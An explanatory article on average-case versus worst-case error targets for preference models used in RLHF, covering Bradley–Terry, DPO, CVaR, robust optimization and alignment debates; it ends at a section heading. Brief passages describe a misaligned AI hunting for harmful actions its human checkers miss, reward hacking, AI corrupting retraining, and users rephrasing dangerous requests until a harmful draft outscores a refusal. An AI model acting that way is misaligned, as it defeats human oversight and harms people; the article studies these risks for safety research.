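# Average-Case and Worst-Case Error Targets for Learned Human Preference Models

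## Preference models and the ways to measure their error

A preference model, often called a reward model, is a machine-learning model that scores responses to a prompt and is trained to give higher scores to the responses people prefer. Its training data consists of many thousands of human comparisons, in each of which a person reads a prompt and two candidate responses and picks the better one. Developers of language models then use the scores in place of human judgments, for example to train a chatbot by reinforcement learning or to choose among several drafts of an answer.

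Every preference model makes mistakes. An average-case measure gives the model's average error over a stated mix of comparisons. A worst-case measure gives the error where the model does worst, which may be on a rare kind of prompt, on an odd response, or for a minority of the people whose preferences it should predict. A new version of a model can improve on average while getting worse on rare prompts, so the choice of measure can determine which version a developer uses.

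Preference models became standard with InstructGPT, the OpenAI system that preceded ChatGPT. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), OpenAI fine-tuned a language model on roughly 10,000 example answers, trained a preference model on comparisons of answers to 33,000 prompts, and then used reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts to raise the scores it gave the language model's answers. Training recipes have since become more complex. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, learned mostly from problems whose answers a program can check, and its training used preference models in the last stage, for general requests.

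### From comparisons to scores

The usual preference model rests on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write $x$ for a prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ for two responses to it, and $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

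where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%. A lead of 2 points gives 88%, and a lead of 5 points more than 99%.

Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive the Bradley–Terry formula from an account of how people choose. A person perceives the true value of each response plus some random noise, and picks the response with the larger total. If the noise terms are independent draws from a standard Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a long right tail), the formula follows exactly. This account assumes one consistent order of responses for each prompt. If people prefer *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a*, no set of scores fits their preferences.

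Training means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the data, a collection of triples $(x, y_w, y_l)$ in which $y_w$ is the response that the person chose (the winner) and $y_l$ the one that the person rejected (the loser). The log loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

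with $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over the data. A comparison that the model gets right by 2 points adds 0.13 to the sum, a tie adds 0.69, and one that it gets wrong by 3 points adds 3.05. The averaging is easy to overlook. Each comparison has the same weight, so a topic that supplies 2% of the comparisons supplies 2% of the terms. Ordinary preference training is average-case training from the start.

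The formula uses only differences between scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding any quantity $f(x)$ that depends only on the prompt to every score for that prompt leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. A raw score of 7 therefore means nothing by itself, and a lower score on one prompt than on another does not show that the response to the first prompt was bad.

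Not every disagreement with a label is a model error. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, points out that labels reflect ambiguity, fatigue, the rater's expertise and disagreement about values. If 70% of people prefer one of two responses, a model with the best possible score gap predicts 70% and still disagrees with three labels in ten. The book also advises against reading a raw score as an absolute amount of value, since training fits only the differences between scores. It recommends judging a preference model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration (whether its 70% predictions come true 70% of the time) and the behavior of the system that developers train with it.

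Generative reward models, a newer kind, write a critique before giving a score or a choice. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) classifies most conventional preference models as direct models, which output a number or a preference. Error measures based on choices apply to both kinds.

### From scores to a policy

The policy is the language model whose responses the scores will shape. Write $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability that it gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference policy, the same model before preference training. The standard target is the KL-regularized objective:

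$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\, y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's own responses. The second penalizes drift from the reference policy, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This divergence is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over responses drawn from $\pi$, and it is zero when the two policies agree. The strength of the penalty is set by $\beta > 0$. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the preference model is accurate only on responses like those it was trained on, and the penalty keeps the policy near them.

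The objective has an exact solution,

$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x),$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ sum to one. Each response keeps its old probability times a factor that grows exponentially with its score. One extra point of score multiplies a response's odds against another by 2.7 when $\beta = 1$, and by about 22,000 when $\beta = 0.1$.

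Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, uses this solution to skip the separate preference model. Solve the equation for the score and it reads $r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$. The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the scores of two responses. What remains is a score that the policy itself supplies, $s_\pi(x,y) = \beta\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$. Put into the log loss, it gives the DPO loss:

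$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(s_\pi(x,y_w) - s_\pi(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

A policy trained this way contains an implicit preference model with score $s_\pi$, and one can count its wrong choices as with any other preference model. The gradient of the loss gives more weight to pairs that the implicit scores misorder, but the loss is still an average over the data.

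### Error measures from mild to severe

Let $L$ be the loss on one case drawn from a distribution $P$. The simplest choice is the zero-one loss, which is 1 when the model scores the rejected response above the chosen one and 0 otherwise.

*Average error* is $\mathbb{E}_P[L]$. It depends on $P$, and the choice of $P$ matters more than it may seem. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested over 100 preference models on 1,865 prompts in six domains. For most prompts, the model has to pick the one right response out of four. The overall score is the unweighted mean of the six domain scores, although the domains contain between 102 and 495 prompts each. By that mean, Contextual AI's LMUnit-llama3.1-70b led Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by 80.5 to 79.5. Weighting the domains by their numbers of prompts instead increases the lead to about five points.

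*Quantile error*, known in finance as value at risk, is the smallest value that the loss exceeds in at most a fraction $\alpha$ of cases. It marks where the tail of large losses begins, but doesn't measure how large the losses in that tail are. Suppose that 97% of cases have no loss, 2% have a loss of 1 and 1% have a loss of 10. The quantile error at $\alpha = 2\%$ is 1, and it remains 1 if the loss of 10 becomes 100.

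*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average loss within the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1} F^{-1}(p)\,dp,$$

where $F^{-1}(p)$ is the loss that a share $p$ of cases does not exceed. In the case just described CVaR starts at 5.5 and jumps to 50.5. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, define it for investment portfolios as the expected loss once the loss has reached the quantile, which makes it at least as large as the quantile. (They index it by the confidence level, so their 0.95 is $\alpha = 5\%$.) That wording needs a loss without jumps. Zero-one loss has nothing but jumps, and the integral covers it. *Quantile Risk Control* (2022) puts the mean, the quantile and CVaR in one family of weighted averages of loss quantiles, and *Prompt Risk Control* (2023) carries the family over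 to language models, with the average loss of the worst-off 15% as an example of CVaR.

*Worst-slice error* and *worst-group error* require someone to name the parts in advance. A slice is a set of prompts with a shared property, such as a topic or a language, and a group is a set of people. If the parts are $g = 1, \dots, m$ and $P_g$ is the distribution of cases within part $g$, the measure is the largest of the averages, $\max_g \mathbb{E}_{P_g}[L]$. On RewardBench 2, both models above do worst at following precise instructions, such as "Answer without the letter u". LMUnit scores 48.8 there and Gemini 61.9, which reverses the order of the two models. The gap between the average and the worst part can be far larger. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained an image classifier to tell waterbirds from landbirds. It reached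 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on its worst group. The smallest group, waterbirds photographed against land, had 56 of the 4,795 training pictures.

*Worst-distribution error* drops the named parts. It is the highest average loss over all distributions $Q$ within a distance $\rho$, the radius, of the observed one:

$$\sup_{Q:\; d(Q,P)\le\rho} \mathbb{E}_Q[L].$$

A common distance between distributions is total variation, $d(Q,P) = \tfrac12\sum_z |Q(z)-P(z)|$, the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The worst-case error is the largest expected error over all distributions $Q$ within a chosen radius of $P$. At radius 0 it equals the average error under $P$, and at radius 1 every distribution is allowed. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) trains a model to make this worst-case error small. Sagawa and colleagues warn that a general set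 of distributions can include implausible ones, and that training against them makes a model too pessimistic.

*Maximum error* is the largest loss on any single prompt. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) studies small perturbations of one input and relaxes the maximum by ignoring a chosen small fraction of them. As that fraction approaches zero, the relaxed measure approaches the strict worst case, apart from events of probability zero.

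The order of severity is only a rule of thumb. The average never exceeds CVaR, and no measure exceeds the maximum. But CVaR can exceed the worst-slice error, because the worst 2% of cases can come from anywhere in the data, while a slice holding 2% of the cases usually includes some that the model gets right.

### Two models and a rare slice

Suppose two preference models are tested on 10,000 comparisons, of which 98% are ordinary and 2% concern dangerous requests, such as requests for help with a weapon. Model A gets 5% of each kind wrong, which is 490 ordinary comparisons and 10 dangerous ones. Model B gets 3% of the ordinary comparisons wrong and 60% of the dangerous ones, which is 294 and 120. B has the lower average error, 4.14% against 5%, but it does worse than random guessing on dangerous requests.

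| Measure (zero-one loss) | Model A | Model B | Lower error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 5% | 4.14% | B |
| Quantile error, all but the worst 1% | 1 | 1 | tie |
| CVaR, worst 10% of comparisons | 50% | 41.4% | B |
| CVaR, worst 2% of comparisons | 100% | 100% | tie |
| Worst slice | 5% | 60% | A |
| Worst distribution, radius 0.1, any comparison may gain weight | 15% | 14.14% | B |
| Worst distribution, radius 0.1, only the mix of the two slices may change | 5% | 9.84% | A |
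| Maximum over single comparisons | 1 | 1 | tie |

The maximum zero-one error is useless here because it is 1 for any model that gets at least one comparison wrong, as each of these models does. This holds even if the model's only mistake is that it disagrees with a carelessly chosen label.

CVaR and the unrestricted radius do no better at exposing B, even though they are the standard tools of worst-case analysis. Zero-one loss treats every mistake as equally bad, so mistakes of any kind can fill the worst fraction of cases. For a model with average error $e$, CVaR is $e/\alpha$ and the worst-case error within a total-variation radius $\rho$ is $e + \rho$, both capped at 1, so each rises and falls with the average. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) proved in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that the same holds for a whole family of distances, the f-divergences.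 Whatever the radius, worst-case zero-one error ranks any two classifiers exactly as their average error does, so long as it stays below 1.

A worst-case target therefore needs more information, such as a grouping of requests into slices. If only the shares of the two slices can change, B's error rises with the share of dangerous requests and passes A's when that share reaches 3.5%. A is the safer choice for a developer whose users might send dangerous requests twice as often as they appear in the test data.

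Errors can also be weighted by severity. If a mistake on a dangerous request counts as 10 and an ordinary mistake as 1, CVaR over the worst 2% is 1.45 for A and 6.4 for B. The average also switches to favoring A, at 0.059 against 0.149 for B, and it does so once a dangerous mistake counts for more than about 1.8 ordinary ones. The maximum is still tied, at 10.

Distinguishing the two models by their maximum error requires a margin, the amount by which the wrong response outscores the right one. If A's worst mistake has a margin of 0.3 points and B's has a margin of 6, their largest log losses are 0.85 and 6.00. Malik and colleagues use a margin in one of their six domains, where prompts have many right answers ("Name a color of the rainbow"). Part of the score in that domain depends on whether the gap between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones. A maximum margin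 still depends on a single comparison, so one bad label can determine it.

### What "worst" ranges over, and what it is the worst of

In the example, "worst" referred to kinds of prompt. It can also refer to the responses to one prompt, in which case we ask whether the preference model badly overrates any possible response. A test set with two or four responses per prompt covers very few of the possibilities. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, consider both responses and prompts in one measure. They take the worst human rating among a set of candidate responses to each prompt, then control the tail average of those ratings across prompts.

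The problem is different when the parts are groups of people. If the 70 to 30 split on the earlier prompt runs between two groups, each unanimous, then any score that ignores who is asking and puts one response ahead is right for everyone in one group and wrong for everyone in the other. The lowest possible average error is 30%, and the worst-group error is 100%. More data will not change these figures, whereas better data on dangerous requests could well fix model B. The choice of target also changes the ideal scores: average log loss is lowest when the majority's response leads by 0.85 points, and worst-group log loss is lowest when the responses tie. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) avoids the conflict by adding a description of the group to the prompt, so that each group can have its own ranking. It uses the same formula, the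 maximum of $\mathcal{L}(r)$ over groups, when the parts are topics such as math and physics, which makes it easy to forget that the two problems differ.

An error target must also specify whether the error belongs to the preference model or to the policy. Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025) define a worst-distribution target for each in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*. For the preference model, they minimize the highest log loss over all distributions of comparisons within $\rho$ of the training data, so prompts, responses and labels may all shift. For the policy, they maximize the lowest value of the KL-regularized objective over distributions of prompts within $\rho$, while the responses come from the policy itself. The policy's target treats the learned scores $\hat r$ as true, so it protects against an unfavorable mix of prompts but not against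 errors in the scores. Adding a function of the prompt, $f(x)$, to the scores does not change the ordinary objective's solution, but it can change which prompts have the lowest value. The worst prompts for the policy therefore depend partly on an offset that the comparisons do not determine, unless it is fixed, for instance by setting the average score on each prompt to zero.

The natural measure for a policy is regret, the true value it loses against the best available policy. A preference model's error rate is a poor guide to how well the resulting policy will do. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four small language models with each of 13 preference models, using another preference model, ArmoRM, to stand in for true human preferences. They correlated each preference model's ranking accuracy, the share of test examples on which it puts the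 right response first, with the true improvement of the resulting policy. The correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, even for versions of the measure that do not penalize harmless mistakes. Similarly, Malik and colleagues found that a high-scoring preference model can give a much worse policy when the two do not descend from the same base model.

Shang and colleagues attribute the weak link to the fact that the effect of a wrong score depends on how often the initial policy produces the response. If it almost never does, the error has little effect over a training run of limited length. A wrongly low score on a mediocre response can help, because training otherwise tends to stall there. Model B's 60% might consist of pairs in which both responses refuse the dangerous request and differ only in courtesy, in which case a policy trained on B could be quite safe. It might also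 consist of pairs in which B scores working instructions above a refusal. If the initial policy sometimes produces such instructions, training will make them more frequent.

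## The arguments for average and for worst-case targets

Model B has a 60% error rate on dangerous requests. Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm a mistake can do and whether the developers can correct it in time. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop training from human comparisons, has argued for both targets. He holds that good average performance is enough if no small number of decisions matters much, but that if a single decision can do irreversible damage, the system needs a guarantee that covers even its rarest failures.

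### Low stakes and retraining

Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only average behavior over long periods matters. "Long" means much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain the system. A chatbot that drafts marketing emails comes close, since a bad draft wastes a minute of somebody's time.

The argument concerns changes in the mix of inputs. If the share of dangerous requests jumps from 2% to 20%, Model B's average error rises from 4.14% to 14.4%, or about 1,000 extra mistakes in the next 10,000 comparisons. If each mistake does little harm, the developers don't need to foresee the change. They can label some of the new requests, retrain, and accept the extra mistakes.

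To make this precise, let a system receive inputs $x_1, \dots, x_T$ and give outputs $y_1, \dots, y_T$. Write $U_t(y)$ for the expected total utility if the system gives output $y$ at step $t$ and behaves as an aligned model would at every later step. Let $\rho$ be the most that one decision can matter, so that $U_t(y) - U_t(y') \le \rho$ for any two outputs. (This $\rho$ is an amount of utility and has nothing to do with the radius $\rho$ of distributionally robust optimization.) Finally, let $k$ be the latency: before the decision at step $t+k$, developers have time to train on all data up to step $t$. The low-stakes goal is a total utility within

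$$O\big(\rho\, k \sqrt{T}\big)$$

of what an aligned model would achieve, where $O(\cdot)$ leaves out a constant factor.

The square root makes the goal useful because the permitted loss per decision falls as the number of decisions grows. With a constant of 1 and $k = 100$, the permitted loss over a million decisions is $100{,}000\rho$, or $0.1\rho$ per decision. Over a hundred million decisions, it is $0.01\rho$ per decision. But if one decision could destroy everything of value, an amount $V$, then $\rho = V$ and the permitted loss exceeds $V$ from the first decision on, so the bound does not rule out even that loss.

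Why should training achieve such a bound? Let $y^*_t$ be the output that an aligned model would give at step $t$. Giving $y_t$ and behaving well ever after leads to the same expected utility as behaving well from step $t+1$, so $U_t(y_t) = U_{t+1}(y^*_{t+1})$. The total loss then splits into the costs of single decisions:

$$U_1(y^*_1) - U_T(y_T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\,U_t(y^*_t) - U_t(y_t)\,\big].$$

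Stochastic gradient descent, which makes many small corrections to a model, is the usual way to train a neural network. It keeps a sum of this kind to the order of $\sqrt{T}$ if the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, so training cannot get stuck above the lowest point) and the comparison is with one fixed model.

The loss of a neural network is not convex, so this is not a proof for the systems that people train. Christiano argues that failing to find the best model handicaps aligned and unaligned systems alike, so the fair comparison is with the best model that training can find. He reads the experimental evidence as broadly fitting a bound of that sort. The argument also requires the system to act at random occasionally, so that training can learn about alternatives. Finally, it requires that retraining works, which means that no AI system can corrupt the process or seize resources before the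 next correction.

For preference models, the more important assumption is that $U_t$ is known exactly. The derivation shows that with a good objective and low stakes, developers don't have to solve robustness separately. But a preference model only estimates the objective, and retraining improves that estimate only where raters can tell that a new response is bad. Christiano accepts that low stakes are therefore not the same as safety. Even if every large change took thousands of small steps, things could deteriorate through steps that people don't understand, while the preference model's average error against the labels would stay low.

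Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) draw a similar distinction in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, a mathematical treatment of badly specified objectives. They note that most known cases of reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score through undesirable behavior, are benign, and that developers can typically fix them by changing the objective. Their argument for catastrophe applies to an objective that judges by consequences and stays fixed while the system becomes sufficiently capable, whereas low-stakes reasoning depends on people continuing to correct the objective.

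### Failures that must not happen once

Christiano uses "catastrophe" to mean an event so bad that people are unwilling to let it happen even once. His example is a self-driving car that speeds up to 65 miles per hour on a residential street and hits a pedestrian.

Average error is a poor guide to rare failures when a system makes many decisions. A failure with a one-in-a-million chance per request has almost no effect on the average, but over ten million independent requests it has a more than 99.99% chance of happening at least once. To keep the chance of any failure in a billion requests below 1%, the failure rate must be about one in a hundred billion.

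Christiano's formal model, learning with catastrophes, has an agent that acts in a series of episodes. Each episode yields a transcript of the agent's observations and actions, and a reward between 0 and 1. During training the developers also have an oracle, such as a person who reads transcripts and marks the catastrophic ones. The oracle can judge any transcript, including invented ones, so training can start before the agent acts in the real world. The oracle is unavailable while the agent acts, because nobody has time to review each action first. A transcript should count as catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible enough that one could expect it to cope.

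This model uses two separate measures of performance, the probability of a catastrophic failure and the total reward if none occurs, so many small successes can't make up for a catastrophe. The benchmark is also a little weaker than usual, because the agent only has to do as well as the best policy that never makes a catastrophic decision, even if a policy that does make one would earn a higher reward.

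The framework applies to a preference model if a transcript consists of a prompt, two responses and their scores. The oracle might mark a transcript as catastrophic when working instructions for a weapon score higher than a refusal. A developer could write such a case today without waiting for a user to send the prompt.

The assumption that some policy avoids catastrophe whatever the environment does is stronger than it looks. If the oracle judges only outcomes and the environment can produce any outcome, no policy qualifies, because in some environments disaster follows every action. The developers must therefore either limit what the environment can do or have the oracle judge the decision itself, given what the agent could know.

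With unlimited use of the oracle, the problem has a simple solution, which Christiano calls hardening. Before each episode, the trainer runs the agent in every possible environment. If any transcript is catastrophic, the trainer adds it to the training data with a reward of −1, retrains the agent, and starts the search again. If the agent is a competent learner, the process ends, because the number of corrections is limited by the time the agent needs to learn a catastrophe-free policy.

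The search is difficult because the number of environments grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about $10^{94}$ prompts of 20 tokens. Adversarial training replaces the full search with a second model, the adversary, that learns to produce inputs on which the agent fails. The two models play a set number of rounds. Each time the adversary succeeds, the result becomes training data for both models and the rounds start over. The agent faces a real episode only after the adversary has failed in every round.

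This makes the search feasible but gives up the guarantee. To illustrate the weakness, Christiano supposes that finding the $N$th failure takes $2^N$ seconds. At that rate, the search reaches the 16th failure within a day but only the 24th within a year, while situations that the adversary never tried keep arising. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes a later variant, which estimates how likely a process for generating inputs is to cause a catastrophe, even if it has not yet caused one.

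Christiano distinguishes benign failures from malign ones. In a benign failure, a system handles a new situation badly, and the result may be erratic or serve an outside attacker. In a malign failure, the system remains competent but applies its abilities to an unintended goal. Benign failures can still be disastrous where the stakes are high, but Christiano considers it neither necessary nor possible to eliminate them in the worst case. He hopes to exclude malign failures by finding a model that leaves a wide margin around anything irreversible. There may be many such models, because they do not have to copy every detail of human preferences.

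Learned preferences can blur the line between benign and malign failure. Christiano gives the example of a system that predicts what people want and then searches all strategies for the one with the highest predicted value. A small prediction error that would be harmless if nothing acted on it then directs a capable search toward the wrong goal. Christiano hopes to make the line clearer by aiming for systems that accept correction instead of systems that optimize a guess about human preferences, but describes this hope as speculative.

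### What a guarantee costs

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, doubts that the available methods can deliver worst-case guarantees at scale. Adversarial training has to find every way a system could fail, and it is hard to know whether it has. Formal verification, which proves that a model has some property on all inputs, needs an exact statement of the property, and nobody can write down what people want. Tools that show what happens inside a model add some safety, but they guarantee nothing unless they reveal every failure in a form that people understand. Shah also expects a guarantee to take orders of magnitude more queries to the model than training does, and he expects that ratio to increase as the environment grows more complex.

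Christiano replied that the resources needed to meet a worst-case target depend on the property. A property is "easy" if a random model already has it, or if every model is close to one that has it. If the system's main task is hard and uses nearly all of its capacity, verifying an easy property as well may require few additional resources. Shah agreed that worst-case targets do not always require many more resources. Never producing a particular string of text is probably an easy property, but ranking every possible pair of responses correctly is certainly not. Christiano gives a similar example from image recognition, where a network that correctly classifies all slight alterations of natural images probably has to be larger than one that correctly classifies most of them.

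Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher whose doctoral thesis used worst-case assumptions, has a more basic objection, which is that most such assumptions make the problem impossible. If unseen cases can be anything, past data carries no information about them. Steinhardt adds in *All of jsteinhardt's Comments + Replies* that the solution with the best worst case will usually be unacceptably bad.

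Suppose a preference model's scores for two responses differ by $z$, and either response may be labeled as preferred. The larger of the two possible log losses is $\log(1 + e^{|z|})$, which is smallest at $z = 0$, where it equals 0.69. If "worst" ranges over all labels, the best preference model therefore gives every response the same score, which requires no data and makes the model useless for comparing responses.

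David Dalrymple (davidad) replied to jsteinhardt that optimizing and satisficing are easy to confuse here. Let $L(\theta, c)$ be the loss of model $\theta$ on case $c$. Optimizing for the worst case means choosing the $\theta$ with the smallest $\max_c L(\theta, c)$. Satisficing means finding a $\theta$ for which that maximum stays below an acceptable level. According to Dalrymple, optimizing for the worst case is usually easier than optimizing for the average. Only each model's largest loss matters when comparing models. He says satisficing for the worst case is harder than for the average, and typically impossible in machine learning. The average loss never exceeds the maximum, so a model that is acceptable in the worst case is also acceptable on average, but the reverse is often false.

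Suppose that a log loss of 0.3 is acceptable in the example. A model that predicts 95% of the labels correctly, always with a gap of 2 points, has an average loss of 0.23 and meets that target. No model can meet it in the worst case, because the lowest worst-case loss that any model can reach is 0.69. We therefore learn little from a developer's report of training for the worst case unless we also know the worst-case loss that the model reached.

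A narrower worst-case target may still be feasible. No learner can guarantee correct predictions in the worst case, but one may be able to guarantee low regret, because regret compares the learner with the best available model, which is scored on the same unpredictable labels. Steinhardt objects only to careless worst-case assumptions. One can treat a single feature, such as the mix of topics, as worst-case and rely on data for the rest. But one has to choose that feature carefully, and Steinhardt's own attempt to combine minimal statistical assumptions with worst-case assumptions about everything else proved too brittle in practice.

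### Adversaries and bad odds

People also assume the worst for different reasons, without noticing that their reasons differ. Buck Shlegeris, an alignment researcher, has listed several. Somebody may be optimizing against us, or most of the possible outcomes may be bad. A researcher may want a solution that works under any conditions, as cryptographers do when they assume that an eavesdropper reads every message. They choose that assumption for its simplicity, so the rarity of eavesdropping is no objection to it. Someone else may expect things to go well but work on the bad scenarios because effort makes the most difference there. There may also be many unlikely ways to fail. If there are a hundred, each with an independent 1% chance, the chance that at least one occurs is 63%. Finally, people tend to be too optimistic about their plans.

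The reason to use a true worst-case measure is that the preference model is being optimized against. Shlegeris imagines ten smart people checking a misaligned AI's proposed actions for hidden traps. Even if only a tiny fraction of all possible actions are harmful, the AI will look for one that they miss, so blocking only some of its options achieves very little.

Ordinary users can do the same to a preference model. Suppose a developer uses model A or B to choose between a refusal and a harmful draft, and a user rephrases a dangerous request until the model scores the harmful draft higher. If mistakes are independent, the user's chance of success passes 95% after four attempts against B and after 59 against A. The extra attempts make A safer if each one risks detection, but if users can retry without that risk, A is hardly safer than B, even though its worst-slice error is twelve times lower.

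When nothing is searching for bad cases, the risk depends on how common they are. Shlegeris gives the example of a training process that might produce a misaligned model but doesn't select for one. If half of the models it could produce are fine, the chance of a good result is about half, and removing some of the bad ones improves the odds in proportion. An average-case measure suits this problem if it averages over the right distribution.

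Even a fairly accurate judge of plans can fail to find good ones when they are rare, as one dispute illustrates. jsteinhardt argued that if people can tell good plans from bad, an optimizer can find the good ones even when they are rare. Finding a one-in-a-hundred plan takes about 7 bits of information, and finding a one-in-ten-billion plan takes about 33, which is not hopeless. Steinhardt proposed training a preference model on human judgments of the plans and then optimizing against it. Another participant objected that people would have to judge about a hundred million plans, at ten hours each, before they could expect to see a good one, which would take some 100,000 years. Steinhardt replied that this holds only if all the other plans look equally bad, and that in practice people would compare and rank them. The critic agreed that rankings would help but doubted that they would help enough.

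Even a well-trained model will make mistakes. Suppose it accepts one bad plan in a million. If there are 100 bad plans for every good one, then good plans outnumber bad ones by 10,000 to 1 among those it accepts. With the same error rate but $10^{50}$ bad plans for every good one, the accepted bad plans outnumber the good by $10^{44}$ to 1. Steinhardt expected repeated checks and several sources of information to lower the error rate much further, which they would do to the extent that the checks do not all fail on the same plans.

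Training a policy on preference scores selects for high scores, so it tends to find responses that the preference model overrates, even if nobody involved is hostile. The rarity of such errors is therefore less reassuring than it would be if responses were drawn at random.

### Weighting mistakes by severity

There is a third position, which keeps the average and counts each mistake by its cost. If slice $g$ makes up a share $p_g$ of the cases, the model's error rate there is $e_g$, and a mistake there costs $w_g$, the expected cost per case is

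$$\sum_g p_g\, w_g\, e_g.$$

Suppose a mistake on a dangerous request has a weight of 100 and an ordinary mistake has a weight of 1. Model A's expected loss per comparison is then $0.98 \times 0.05 + 0.02 \times 0.05 \times 100 = 0.149$, and model B's is $0.98 \times 0.03 + 0.02 \times 0.60 \times 100 = 1.229$. B's loss is about eight times A's, so a weighted average is enough to rank A above B without any worst-case rule.

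When the stakes of a decision are known, an average weighted by those stakes is hard to improve on. Worst-slice error would also reject B if the 2% slice contained requests for haiku, where a mistake is tolerable. The weighted average uses the same error rates but gives the haiku errors little weight.

Weighting errors by severity requires knowing the severities and frequencies, and the choice between A and B can depend on numbers that nobody knows well. If only one request in 10,000 is dangerous, B is again better at a weight of 100, with a weighted error of 0.036 against 0.050 for A. A mistake on a dangerous request would have to count for about 360 ordinary mistakes before A became the better choice. If one request in a million is dangerous, it would have to count for about 36,000. Since the weight multiplies the frequency, a tenfold error in either has the same effect. Worst-slice error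 does not depend on the frequencies, which is a good reason to report it when they are guesses.

Training can use the same weights. Christiano recommends oversampling high-stakes decisions and scaling down each one's contribution by the same factor, which keeps the total correct and prevents a few huge terms from dominating individual training steps. In the example with weight 100, dangerous comparisons carry 67% of the total weight, so a developer could draw two thirds of the training examples from them and count all examples equally. Oversampling adds no information, though, because it only repeats the same two hundred dangerous comparisons. Christiano concedes that the learning problem is simply hard when the stakes are very high and the cases are very rare.

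With catastrophes the weights also get out of hand. If a mistake has infinite cost, every model with any chance of making it has an infinite expected cost, and the average no longer distinguishes between a risk of one in ten and one in a billion. One way to combine the two targets is

$$\mathbb{E}_{o,a}\big[f(o,a)\big] \;-\; \max_{o}\, c\big(o, \pi(o)\big),$$

where $f$ is the ordinary performance of action $a$ after observation $o$, and $c$ is a bounded penalty for catastrophic behavior by the policy $\pi$. A critic of Christiano's approach wrote it this way in order to attack it. Real value, the critic argued, does not add up across decisions. One wrong character can break a whole program, and many small errors that all point in the same direction can do damage that none of them would do alone. Christiano replied that the catastrophe term was never meant to solve this. Its purpose is to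 keep the weights on rare decisions from growing too large.

Anthropic, a leading developer, has published a mixed target of roughly this kind in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its language model Claude to behave. For most requests, Claude is meant to weigh benefits against drawbacks, considering factors that include the probability of harm, its severity, whether it can be reversed and how many people it affects. Refusing is never automatically the safe choice, because unhelpful answers have drawbacks too.

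The constitution suggests imagining that 1,000 different users sent the same message and choosing the best response to all of them. This is a severity-weighted average over senders. If a fraction $q$ of them would cause harm $H$ and each of the others would gain a benefit $b$, answering is worthwhile when $(1-q)\,b > qH$. The constitution says that some tasks are harmless enough to carry out even if most people who ask mean ill, and that others are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one user in a million could do harm with them. Under the formula, refusing when $q$ is one in a million makes sense once $H$ is about a million times $b$.

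For a few behaviors, the constitution replaces weighing with firm rules. For instance, Claude should never help create biological weapons, whatever its instructions. Anthropic explains that firm rules make a model's behavior more predictable, transparent and testable, but can work badly in situations nobody anticipated. With these rules, Claude also doesn't have to estimate a very small probability and a very large harm during a conversation, when the person asking may be lying about both.

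These targets directly affect the training data, because Claude uses the constitution to rank possible responses and Anthropic can train later models on the rankings. But a firm rule in the constitution does not guarantee the trained model's worst-case behavior. Anthropic warns that Claude's behavior may depart from the document. The constitution also says that Claude is not the last line of defense against misuse, since Anthropic and the businesses that deploy the model can have their own safeguards.

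## How optimizing a policy enlarges a preference model's rare errors

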